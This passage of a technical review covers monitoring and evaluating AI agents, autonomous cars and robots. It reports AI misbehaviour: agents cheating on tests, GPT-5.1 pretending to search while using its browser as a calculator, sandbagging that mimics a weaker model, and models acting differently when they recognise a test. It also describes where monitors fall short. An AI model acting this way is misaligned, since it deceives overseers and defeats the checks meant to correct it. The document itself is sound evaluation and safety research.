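Reading test logs can reveal that a time limit lowered an agent's score. A profile of Transluce on 3Blue1Brown's website describes how Docent helped explain why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs and the older one in 29%. Transluce attributes the drop to time-outs, not performance, but slowness is a defect if the agent's users have deadlines.

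Teams have more reason to look for faults in the tests their agent fails than in those it passes. If they examine only the failures, their corrections can raise the score but never lower it, so they should examine passes too. CAISI has used automated review for this purpose, and its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* refers to CAISI's work on finding and fixing examples of cheating in its own tests.

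Once a team has found cheating, it has to decide how to score the affected runs. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 40 pass honestly, 20 pass by cheating and 40 fail. The agent's score is 60% if the cheating runs count as passes, 40% if they count as failures, and 50% if the team leaves them out. Counting the cheating runs as failures treats the agent as unable to do those tasks honestly, which the runs don't establish. The team should report the number of cheating runs and the score under each rule.

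### Replaying production conversations

Records of past use include many situations that developers did not think to test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI uses such records. The team takes conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. The team then uses an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and language-model graders to count the known kinds. The study used about 1.3 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

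The only significant new fault OpenAI knew of in this traffic was *calculator hacking*, in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues report that their audit "would have surfaced" this before release. Their analysis was retrospective, although one sentence in OpenAI's shorter account, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the impression that the audit did surface the fault before release. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

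They also forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the production figures, although they had updated their method after the model's release. Across the releases studied, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When a rate changed by at least that factor, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. Across all 20 kinds, however, the simulation was not clearly more accurate than assuming that the rates would stay the same.

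The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, with 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies in simulation and 35.2 in production, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments. Such errors also make faults harder to find, because an audit of 100,000 simulated replies would contain about two examples instead of 35.

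OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a test would need about 600,000 messages to have a 95% chance of including even one example.

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that they don't look like tests. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, which would make its logs a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests. It classified about 99% to 100% of transcripts from ordinary evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

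Agents are harder to simulate because their tools read and change files and websites. In a trial using about 120,000 internal coding sessions, a second language model simulated the tools' responses. It had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4, given one real and one simulated ending, mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the second model lacked that access, the judge was wrong 11.6% of the time. The original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path, as it may well do when it behaves unexpectedly.

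### Faults that look ordinary

Run E has the lowest score in the table, so ranking would reveal its wrong fix only with an added signal, such as the result of an extra test. Even someone reading the trace would have to know the code well or test the missing value to notice the mistake.

Some faults may not be visible in any single transcript. METR points out that skilled sandbagging could look exactly like the work of a weaker model. In its tests, hiding the model's reasoning from the reviewer made sandbagging harder to detect but had little effect on the detection of reward hacking. METR suggests comparing performance across tasks instead. For example, a model that solves 80% of hard problems but only 50% of easier ones of the same kind deserves a closer look, even if each failure seems innocent.

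Other faults develop only over long runs, so a method that replays one reply at a time is unlikely to reproduce them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, during which the company observed new kinds of failure that its existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) mapped 262 papers related to validating AI agents and classed only 14 under temporal validity, which concerns whether an agent's behaviour stays acceptable over long periods and after updates.

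## Monitoring vehicles and robots in operation

A reviewer can spend an hour on a trace, but a monitor in a moving car may have only a few hundredths of a second per camera frame. In that time it has to compute an anomaly score from the image, the network's activations, or the car's speed and planned steering, and combine it with recent scores. If this takes longer than the time between frames, the monitor has to skip frames or fall further behind with each one.

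### Computing time and warning time

At 20 frames per second, a monitor has 50 milliseconds to check each frame. Grewal and colleagues timed several driving monitors on an eight-core desktop processor. SelfOracle, the autoencoder-based crash monitor described earlier, took 12.8 milliseconds per image. ThirdEye, a later monitor, computes its score from a map of the parts of the image that most influence the driving network. It took at least 250 milliseconds per image, so at 20 frames per second it could check only about one frame in six.

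The warning also has to come early enough for the car to stop. If v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration under braking,

warning needed = delay + v/(2a)

The delay includes the time to compute the score, to collect enough odd frames to trigger an alarm, and to apply the brakes. Suppose it is 0.7 seconds. At 30 miles per hour on a dry road, where a is about 7 m/s², the second term is about 1 second, so the alarm has to come 1.7 seconds before the crash. At 60 miles per hour, it has to come 2.6 seconds before. If the car hands control to a driver who needs three seconds to react, the alarm has to come three seconds earlier.

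Combining scores from several frames reduces false alarms but delays warnings. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of using the scores on robot tasks. Judging each moment alone gave early warnings but flagged most of the successful runs. Adding up all the scores since the start of the run was more accurate but gave much later warnings. Adding up only the recent scores, over a sliding window, fell between the two, and they chose this method for their own monitor.

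They also found that running totals detect failures mainly because failed runs last longer. Suppose every step adds 1 to the total, successful runs take 100 steps, and failed runs continue to a limit of 300. A threshold of 150 then separates the two groups perfectly, but the alarm comes after a successful run would have ended, and a simple time limit would work just as well.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

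*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture with two monitors. The *function monitor* checks whether the car's perception models agree, and the *anomaly monitor* checks whether the scene resembles their training data. The perception models are neural networks that use different sensors, such as a camera and a lidar (a laser scanner). Each lists the class, position and orientation of nearby objects.

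The function monitor works as follows:

1. It computes a *Safe Zone* around the car from the speed, steering angle, braking distance and size of the vehicle.
2. It ignores objects outside this zone. The sensors have different ranges, so disagreements about distant objects would cause many needless alarms.
3. It compares the class, distance and size of the remaining objects across the models.
4. It raises an alarm if the differences exceed limits that engineers derived from a hazard analysis. A voting component then excludes any model that disagrees with the majority.

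The anomaly monitor applies an autoencoder or a similar network to the camera image. It should flag new objects and familiar objects behaving in new ways, such as a cyclist doing a wheelie. Its alarm should switch the car to a simpler perception system without neural networks, which groups lidar points into clusters and treats rectangular clusters as vehicles and cylindrical ones as pedestrians. An alarm from either monitor also starts a recording for later training. The project's sensors produce about 33 gigabytes per kilometre, so recording only when there is an alarm takes much less storage than keeping everything.

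The two monitors complement each other. Models can give conflicting outputs for an ordinary object, so the function monitor can catch some failures that the anomaly monitor misses. The function monitor can't catch an error that all the models share.

Aslam and colleagues at Clausthal University of Technology tried the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. To test the function monitor, they put a box with a poster of a car in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar model detected only a few points and assigned no class. When the box entered the Safe Zone, the monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop.

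The test used only two perception models, so there was no majority when they disagreed. The monitor could detect the disagreement but could not determine which model was right, so stopping was the safe choice. Testing the voting would require a third model.

To test the anomaly monitor, the researchers had a person lie down in the road. The training data contained pedestrians but none lying down, and the monitor flagged the scene and stopped the car. The researchers then retrained the perception model on the recording and repeated the scene. The model recognised the person, and the monitor raised no alarm. They count this as a success, but they don't report how the car responded to the person without the emergency stop. The second scene also closely resembled the recording used for retraining, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would recognise people lying in other positions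 or places.

The abstract refers to "extensive vehicle testing", but the paper describes these few staged scenes, calls the evaluation qualitative, and gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The researchers also didn't test the switch to the simpler perception system, which might have trouble with the same scene if a person lying down doesn't match the shape it expects a pedestrian to have.

### Driving monitors after SelfOracle

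The driving monitors that followed SelfOracle have more quantitative results, but these come from a simulator. In *DeepGuard*, Hussain, Ali and Hong (2021) kept SelfOracle's method of setting the threshold and its general design, which combines an autoencoder with time-series analysis. Their time-series step is an autoregressive model, which predicts the next reconstruction error from a weighted sum of recent ones. They tested it in the same simulator with the same three driving-network designs.

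Adding up the counts for DeepGuard's variational autoencoder gives a detection rate of 84% (511 of 607 failures), a false-alarm rate of 12% and a precision of 35%. The figures for SelfOracle are 77%, 12% and 28%. But the SelfOracle counts in the comparison are identical to those in the original study, so the two monitors were evidently tested on different drives. Failures were also more frequent in the DeepGuard drives, and this alone accounts for most of the difference in precision.

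Hussain and colleagues compare DeepGuard's 93% on its best driving network with SelfOracle's average of 77%. This makes the gap look larger, because SelfOracle reached 81% on that network. They also set no minimum warning time, whereas SelfOracle had to raise the alarm more than four seconds before the failure. DeepGuard slows or stops the car as the error rises, and they report that this prevented 87% to 89% of the failures it predicted.

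Grewal and colleagues compared monitors on the same recorded drives, which contained 265 failures, and checked for alarms one, two and three seconds before each failure. Their own monitors use the driving network's uncertainty. A *deep ensemble* is several copies of the network trained from different random starting points, and its score is the variance of their steering angles. *Monte Carlo dropout* runs a single network repeatedly with random neurons switched off and measures how much its outputs vary.

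The table averages the results over three sets of drives. One had severe weather or darkness, one had milder weather, and one had sunny weather but deliberately faulty driving networks.

| Monitor | Detected 1 s ahead | 2 s ahead | 3 s ahead | Precision 3 s ahead | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 97% | 84% | 71% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 99% | 84% | 89% | 17.7 ms |
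| Dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 95% | 83% | 34% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 53% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% | over 260 ms |

An alarm one second before a crash is too late to stop a car at 30 miles per hour, according to the stopping calculation above, though it could still slow the car before impact. The columns for two and three seconds are therefore more useful, and SelfOracle does much worse than the ensembles in both.

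Most of SelfOracle's misses came from the faulty networks in sunny weather. It detected 89% of failures three seconds ahead in severe conditions, but only 41% with the faulty networks. The ensemble of 50 detected 81% of the faulty networks' failures. These failures happened in familiar surroundings, so they should be hard for an input monitor to detect. The result also supports the suspicion that SelfOracle's early warnings in bad weather were mostly responses to the weather itself.

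The ensembles' success with faulty networks is harder to interpret. Grewal and colleagues trained new networks for the ensembles and, it appears, applied them to recordings of other networks driving. The ensemble may therefore have reacted to the car's unusual position as it drifted off course, not to uncertainty in the network that was steering. That would still be a useful alarm, but it would require running an ensemble of non-faulty networks alongside the faulty one.

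They also chose the best settings for every monitor using the same drives they reported results on, so all the figures are probably optimistic. The abstract says that ensembles caught most failures "without any false alarms", even with few networks. That is true of the 50-network ensemble up to two seconds ahead, but the 5-network ensemble had a precision of only about 42% in severe conditions.

The paper gives no false-alarm rate per hour. The ensembles' thresholds were set for a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which would mean 3.6 false alarms per hour of normal driving at one check per second. A team would need about 50 minutes of normal driving without an alarm to show that the rate was below that target. The study had three normal drives of one lap each, which it also used to set the thresholds.

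### Internal states or visible outputs

ThirdEye and the dropout monitor need access to the inside of the driving network. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested how useful this access is, using two models and large sets of real driving recordings. LaneSegNet maps the nearby lanes from seven cameras, and it counted as failing if its lanes were on average more than 0.5 metres from the true ones. VAD plans the car's path for the next three seconds, and it counted as failing if that path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's.

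For each model, they trained small networks to predict failures from different inputs. The table gives the AUROC on separate data.

| What the monitor uses | LaneSegNet | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states | 0.780 | 0.868 |
| Observable information | 0.825 | 0.924 |
| Both | 0.811 | 0.917 |

For LaneSegNet, the observable information was the predicted lanes, summarised by features such as confidence, length and curvature. For VAD, it was the planned path, the car's own motion and a driving command such as "turn left". The two columns concern different models and different failures, so they don't show that VAD is easier to monitor.

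Adding internal states to the observable information did not help in either case. For LaneSegNet, the AUROC changed by −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to 0.008). Repeating the training with five random starting points gave a change of +0.006 (interval −0.016 to 0.027). These results are consistent with a small benefit for these monitors, but not a large one.

In the VAD test, failure was defined by the planned path, so a monitor that used the path had an advantage. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with failures that depend on the surroundings, which the observable information doesn't include. For plans that touched the edge of the road, the monitor with observable information scored 0.818 and the one with internal states scored 0.780. For plans that passed within a metre of a vehicle or pedestrian, they scored 0.703 and 0.705 respectively.

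In one test, failure meant a path error above 2 metres or a new collision. The internal states scored 0.844, while the driving command scored 0.753 when combined with the car's motion and 0.815 when combined with the planned path. Combining all three observable inputs raised the score to 0.900. Comparing the internal states with only one of the weaker baselines would therefore have made internal access seem necessary.

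In the same test, 31% of frames were failures. Based on the published figures, if the car rejects the 20% of plans with the highest risk scores, the monitor that uses observable information would catch about 57% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 3%. The monitor that uses internal states would catch 49% with a false-alarm rate of 7%.

Advani and colleagues also scored how unusual the internal states were compared with those from training, but this was a much weaker signal. Its AUROC was 0.64 to 0.73 for LaneSegNet, depending on the layer and features, and 0.50 to 0.53 for VAD, which is no better than guessing. VAD's plans evidently went wrong about as often in familiar scenes as in unfamiliar ones.

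A monitor can also achieve a high AUROC by recognising difficult manoeuvres. When failure meant that the plan's final direction was off by more than 10 degrees, the driving command alone scored 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Within sharp turns, every monitor performed close to chance. An alarm on every turn would not help a driver, so developers should also measure performance within each type of manoeuvre.

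These results suggest starting with the outputs and the vehicle's motion, and adding internal states only if they improve the same monitor on the same test. Developers can often get outputs from a supplier's model when they can't get its activations. But the audit covers only two models and fairly simple monitors, and the monitors were trained on labelled failures, which many teams don't have. The LaneSegNet test also leaves out frames in which no predicted lane matched a real one, and these may include the model's worst errors. The plans in the recordings never controlled the car, so nobody knows which errors would have led to a crash.

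### Robots that handle objects

Robot arms often learn tasks by imitating human demonstrations. The network that chooses the robot's movements is called a *policy*, and many recent policies generate short sequences of movements, partly at random. Collecting examples of failure can damage the robot, so Römer and colleagues designed FIPER, a monitor that learns only from successful runs. It raises an alarm when the robot's observations are unusual and its planned actions are uncertain at the same time.

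FIPER uses two extra networks to measure how unusual an observation is. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on observations from successful runs. Their outputs tend to differ more on new observations than on familiar ones, so the distance between them serves as the anomaly score. Both networks take as input the features that the policy extracts from the camera images.

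FIPER measures uncertainty by sampling many possible action sequences from the policy and computing their *entropy*, a measure of how widely they are scattered. Variance would be misleading here. Suppose half the sampled movements pass an obstacle 9 centimetres to the left and half pass it 9 centimetres to the right. The standard deviation is 9 centimetres, although the movements follow only two clear paths. If the movements are instead spread evenly from 10 centimetres left to 10 centimetres right, many would hit the obstacle, yet the standard deviation is only 5.8 centimetres. Entropy, calculated with 2-centimetre bins, correctly ranks the even spread as more uncertain, at ln 10 ≈ 2.3 compared with ln 2 ≈ 0.7 for the two clear paths.

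FIPER sums each score over a sliding window and sets the two thresholds from successful runs, using 50 runs for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two tasks on real robots. The table gives average results over all five tasks. Alarm times are expressed as a share of the maximum run length and cover only detected failures.

| Alarm rule | Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Time of alarm |
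|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | Varies with time | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Both scores high | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Either score high | Varies with time | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |
| Either score high | Constant | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |

Requiring both signals clearly reduces false alarms, but the headline version still interrupts about a third of successful runs. Unlike the time-varying threshold, the conformal band comes with a guarantee on false alarms, but this covers only successful runs under the original conditions, not those in which the robot copes with a new situation. Ten calibration runs are too few to support a false-alarm limit of 5%. Römer and colleagues also chose the window length and threshold type that worked best on the test tasks.

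In the real-robot tests, one robot folded a rope into a pretzel shape and another pushed a chair to a target position. The *balanced accuracy*, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm, was 0.85 for the rope and 0.96 for the chair. Guessing gives 0.5. Scores were lower on the simulated tasks, from 0.66 to 0.73.

Other monitors learn from failures too. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector for *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The detector reads the model's internal features and outputs a single number indicating how likely the robot is to fail. The researchers trained it on successful and failed runs of some tasks and tested it on others, both in simulation and on real robots.

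*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also predicts what the next movements will lead to. One network estimates the risk of failure from the current camera images. A second uses the proposed movements to predict how the first network's internal summary of the scene will change, and estimates the future risk. ReAP raises an alarm if either risk is too high. The training labels record only whether each run succeeded, so the target risk in a failed run rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

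They compared the monitors on three tasks with a real robot. The table gives the monitors' balanced accuracy and the robot's success rate for each task.

| Task | ReAP | SAFE | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding cloth (60% success) | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Stacking plates (75%) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Picking cubes (50%) | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

FIPER did little better than guessing on cloth, although it had scored 0.85 on rope in its own study, so a good result on one task seems to be weak evidence about another. The differences between ReAP and SAFE on the first two tasks are too small to show which is better, especially as Liu and colleagues were testing their own method and give no error ranges for these scores. On a combined measure that also gives higher scores for earlier alarms, SAFE did slightly better on cloth.

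ReAP's first network uses only camera images, while SAFE uses the policy's internal features. ReAP's performance is consistent with the driving audit's finding that a monitor can do well without access to the policy's internal states. The two tests differ, however, because nobody added SAFE's features to ReAP to see whether they helped.

A balanced accuracy of 0.80 is also less impressive for a robot that rarely fails. If a monitor detects 80% of failures and raises false alarms on 20% of successful runs, 80% of its alarms are correct when half the runs fail, as in the cube task, but only 17% are correct when 5% fail.

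The methods differed more in computing time than in accuracy. The robot's policy took 67 milliseconds to propose its next movements on a data-centre graphics processor. SAFE added almost no time, since it reuses features that the policy has already computed. ReAP's prediction added 14 milliseconds, and its check of the current images took about 10 milliseconds without using the policy. FIPER took 225 milliseconds in total because it needs many proposed action sequences. This may be fast enough for a robot that carries out several movements per proposal, but not for one that has to react to each new image.

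ReAP ran during the real tests, but its alarms didn't change what the robot did, and the other monitors scored the recordings afterwards. The comparison is fair because every monitor scored the same runs, but the tests don't show whether an alarm would have come early enough to save the plate or the cloth.

### An underwater glider off Mallorca

The ALADDIN demonstrator project's *Verification of sensing requirements* describes a trial in which an underwater glider spent 19 days at sea off Mallorca in July 2021. A glider changes its buoyancy to sink and rise, and its wings turn that movement into forward motion. After each dive, the glider sent a reduced set of sensor readings ashore, where a detector had far more time to compute an anomaly score than one in a car would.

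The project trained the detector on records of earlier glider missions. The detector used a *bidirectional generative adversarial network*, which learns to compress normal data and to generate realistic examples. The anomaly score combines the error in reconstructing the readings with a second network's estimate of whether they are normal.

The team began with the glider in working order and then introduced faults on purpose:

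| Stage | Condition of the glider | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal, pitch angle set to 30° | High (false alarm) |
| 2 | Normal, pitch angle set to 18° | High (false alarm) |
| 3 | Normal, pitch angle set to 26° | No false alarm reported |
| 4 | Right wing removed | High |
| 5 | Right wing replaced, left wing removed | High, similar to stage 4 |
| 6 | Three 15.5-gram weights moved from the right wing to the left | Fairly high |
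| 7 | Battery in the wrong position | Fairly high |
| 8 | Battery control mode changed and weights removed from both wings | Fairly high |

The false alarms occurred because the operators had chosen settings, 30° and 18°, that were absent from the training data. The glider itself was working properly. Similarly, the overnight flights broke a rule learned from daytime flights. An operator who knew about the new pitch setting could have dismissed the alarm, but might then have missed a real fault that occurred at the same time.

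The team concluded that the detector correctly found the simulated faults. The scores rose with every fault, and shifting less than 50 grams is a subtler change than losing a wing. But two of the three normal settings also produced high scores, and the account gives no alarm threshold, detection rate or false-alarm rate. The team also never returned the glider to normal after the first fault, so the trial didn't test whether the score would fall again after a repair.

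## Monitoring language-model agents in operation

The glider's false alarms came from unfamiliar settings, and language-model agents meet unfamiliar conditions far more often because users give them such varied work. A coding agent may fix a typo in a menu in one run and move a project to a new database in the next. Its developers can't define a single normal run, so they need a baseline for each type of task.

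### Baselines for each type of task

The table shows invented baselines for the coding agent. Each number is a limit that 99% of past successful runs stayed within.

| Measure | Answering a question about the code | Fixing a bug | Upgrading a library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 15 | 80 | 250 |
| Retries after an error | 2 | 8 | 40 |
| Files changed | 0 | 10 | 400 |
| Data read | 5 MB | 5 MB | 60 MB |
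| Tools and access | Read the project | Read and edit the project, run its tests | The same, and download packages |

Changing one file is unusual in a run that should only answer a question, but normal in the other two columns. A pooled baseline would be too loose here, as it was for the flights. Suppose 90% of runs are bug fixes and 10% are upgrades, and upgrades read far more data. The 1% of runs that read the most data would then all be upgrades, and would make up 10% of the upgrades. A pooled limit set to flag that 1% might be 40 MB. It would raise an alarm on one upgrade in ten, but not on a bug fix that reads 30 MB, which is six times the limit for bug fixes alone.

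Keeping a separate baseline for each type of task requires more records. With the ranked p-values described earlier, an alarm level of 1% requires at least 99 past runs of the same type. If the team monitors four counts, a Bonferroni correction lowers the alarm level for each count to 0.25%, so the team needs at least 399 past runs of each type, and it has none for a new type of task.

An agent's access is easier to monitor with a rule than with a statistic. If the agent has no reason to open customer records while fixing a bug, one attempt is enough to raise an alarm. *TrajAD* (2026) lists invented tool parameters, endless loops and redundant actions as common anomalies, and rules also suit some of these. A schema catches many invalid parameters, and a count of identical calls catches many loops. Redundant actions are harder to catch because each one looks plausible on its own.

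The order of tool calls can also be part of the baseline. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a detector that learns normal behaviour from the sequence of calls and each tool's inputs and outputs. A company can collect this data at the gateway between the agent and its tools, without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports that the TraceAegis detector achieved an F1 above 0.94 but needs labelled templates for each scenario. Another detector in the same review, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, flagged 66.7% of harmless data, which makes it useless in operation. The two results come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

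### A cheap check first, then a language model

Using a language model to read every session is expensive, so Google's *Agent Anomaly Detection* first narrows down which sessions the model reads. Google announced it at its Cloud Next conference in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. It was still in private preview when Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* described the design that September.

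Statistical models and small machine-learning models first scan all traffic for unusual sessions. A language model then reads the flagged sessions, gives a verdict and explains it in plain language. If a case needs closer examination, a third layer analyses the individual tool calls and their parameters.

In Google's example, a company's agent has a tool that lists the company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly, each time with a different starting point, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call produces an error or breaks an explicit rule. The first layer flags the session because the calls are numerous and repetitive. The second layer classifies the exchange as systematic scraping and reports "Resource exhaustion" with critical severity and a probability of 95%. It also recommends measures such as limiting how often the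 user can call the tool.

The 95% is the system's estimate for this one session. Checking the accuracy of such estimates would require collecting many findings with that probability and seeing whether about 95% of them were correct. Neither Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* nor the account by Help Net Security gives a detection rate, false-alarm rate or precision. Whether exporting the catalogue is an anomaly also depends on the company's rules, since a shop assistant might have a good reason to do it. Google is working on letting customers define anomalies for their own business and test the definitions on past traffic, so that each customer could at least count false alarms.

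A hypothetical example shows the trade-off in using the first layer. Of 100,000 sessions a day, 100 contain a real problem. The first layer flags 2,000 sessions, including 70 of the 100 with real problems. The language model correctly flags 90% of the problem sessions it reads and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| Design | Sessions the language model reads | Problems found | False alarms | Precision |
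|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 100,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |
| First layer, then language model | 2,000 | 63 | 97 | 39% |

The first layer cuts the reading by 98% and removes most of the false alarms, but the detection rate falls from 90% to 63%, and a better language model could raise it only to 70%. The first layer misses 30 problems because they look statistically ordinary, such as a wrong fix made in the usual number of steps. A team can estimate this loss by sending a random sample of unflagged sessions to the second layer, as in the review of test logs before release. Harmless sessions that look unusual are probably harder to clear than average ones, so the second layer may raise more false alarms than the example assumes.

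The analysis runs outside the live path, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it can't stop the call it is analysing. An application can fetch the findings and use them to block later calls.

### Predicting failure from part of a run

Google's design looks for unusual or unsafe behaviour. A separate line of research tries to predict whether a run will fail, using only the steps so far. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, describe one such monitor:

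1. A program turns each step into a record of the action, tool, arguments, result and status. A language model helps to write this program, but the monitor doesn't call one during a run.
2. A small network sorts the record into one of several learned event types.
3. A recurrent network, which carries a summary of the earlier steps forward, updates the risk that the run will fail within a chosen number of steps.
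4. The monitor raises an alarm when the risk first reaches a threshold, set on successful runs so that about 10% of them would trigger it.

Each run in the training data needs only a final label of success or failure. In one example, the alarm came at step 13 of a run that failed at step 20.

Huang and colleagues tested the monitor on four benchmarks, covering web browsing, customer service, command-line work and specialised skills. Average detection rates ranged from 56% to 93%. If 5% of an agent's runs failed in use, a monitor with these detection rates and a 10% false-alarm rate would be correct in 23% to 33% of its alarms. The test runs came from the same benchmarks as the training runs, so the results provide little evidence of how well the monitor would work on new kinds of task.

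Ordinary anomaly detection did worse in this comparison. DeepLog and LogBERT, two detectors designed for computer logs, caught between 8% and 56% of the failures on three of the benchmarks. A simpler detector based on activity counts caught most of them, but only just before the runs ended. A language model that scored each step without any training examples was no better than the simple detector at ranking risky steps. Scoring each step is harder than reading a complete session, so this result doesn't show how well Google's second layer works.

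PrefixGuard's event types also allow a separate check of whether the agent followed the rules. Of 265 customer-service runs that the benchmark counted as successful, 21 broke at least one of five rules on tool use. A monitor trained only on the benchmark's labels would treat those runs as good examples.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) merges many traces into a map of states and the steps between them, and reports an AUROC of up to 0.94 for predicting failure from features of those states. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) trains a predictor with 0.6 billion parameters on one model's coding runs and reports that it also worked on three other models.

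*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports less encouraging results from testing five measures of an agent's uncertainty on 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Halfway through a run, no measure had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. The best measure was the agent's own stated confidence, which rose to 0.85 once the run was complete. An alarm at that point can still direct a reviewer to the result, but it comes too late to prevent the run from failing.

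### Separating hard tasks from bad runs

Studies in this area usually calculate AUROC by comparing failed and successful runs across many different tasks. A predictor can therefore score well by identifying hard tasks, even if it can't detect whether a particular run is going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two tasks from Django, a web framework. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving one task nine times and the other once. The predictor assigns a risk of 0.1 to every run of the easier task and 0.9 to every run of the harder one, without examining the runs.

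The AUROC compares each of the 10 failures with each of the 10 successes, which makes 100 pairs:

| | 9 successes on the easy task | 1 success on the hard task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure on the easy task | 9 ties | 1 pair in the wrong order |
| 9 failures on the hard task | 81 pairs in the right order | 9 ties |

Counting ties as half, the *pooled AUROC* is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. The *within-task AUROC* uses only pairs from the same task, which are the 18 ties, so it is 0.50. If w is the share of pairs that come from the same task, the two are related by

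pooled = w × within-task + (1 − w) × cross-task

Here w is 18% because there are only two tasks, but with hundreds of tasks it falls almost to zero. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, fewer than 0.07% of the pairs came from the same task and the same model, so the pooled AUROC gives practically no information about whether a monitor can recognise a bad run.

They measured both values on repeated attempts. The table gives results for 80,036 coding runs by an agent called SWE-agent, using three Llama models.

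| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Failure rate of the task, not the run | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The early signs of failure are weak, but they grow as the run continues. In a second collection of 67,074 runs by a stronger model, however, the within-task AUROC was still about 0.50 after 20 turns, no better than chance. A third collection covered 17 models, and failures were again harder to predict for the stronger ones. The within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.50 for the two strongest. The models also differ in other ways, so the researchers treat this as a correlation. If it holds, tests on older models will overstate how well monitors work on current ones.

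Published monitors had the same weakness. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the monitor from *Automata from Agent Traces* and matched its published result for SWE-agent on complete runs. After one turn, its within-task AUROC was 0.507. They also tested *EarlyEval* (2026), a tool that predicts the outcome of test runs so that developers can stop them early. Its pooled AUROC was up to 0.72 before the agent had acted, but its within-task AUROC was at most 0.52 after the first step. This weakness matters less for the tool's intended use, which is to compare versions of an agent without completing every run, on a benchmark that already has many labelled runs.

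Some studies also score a run at a fixed share of its length, such as 25%. A live monitor can't do this, because nobody knows how long an unfinished run will be. If failed runs tend to be longer, the position of the 25% point helps predict failure. Scoring runs after a fixed number of turns instead lowered the rebuilt monitor's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.57.

Access to the model's internal states did not solve the problem. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict failure from the activations of two models and found average within-task AUROCs of 0.509 and 0.513, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. For one of the models, they had enough data to rule out a value above about 0.55. However, *Doomed from the Start* (2026) concludes that internal activations predict an agent's failure before its visible behaviour does. Both results could be right if the activations mostly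 reflect how hard the task is.

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) adds the model's ability as another possible explanation. The study used 3,492 runs in which seven models each attempted the same 500 software issues once. Any two runs of the same issue came from different models, so a predictor could rank them correctly just by identifying the weaker model. To test for this, Shi and Assunção separated the pairs in which the weaker model failed from those in which the stronger one failed. A predictor that detects bad runs should score above 0.5 on both groups.

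| Information used | All pairs | Same issue, weaker model failed | Same issue, stronger model failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue difficulty (failure rate of 16 other models) | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
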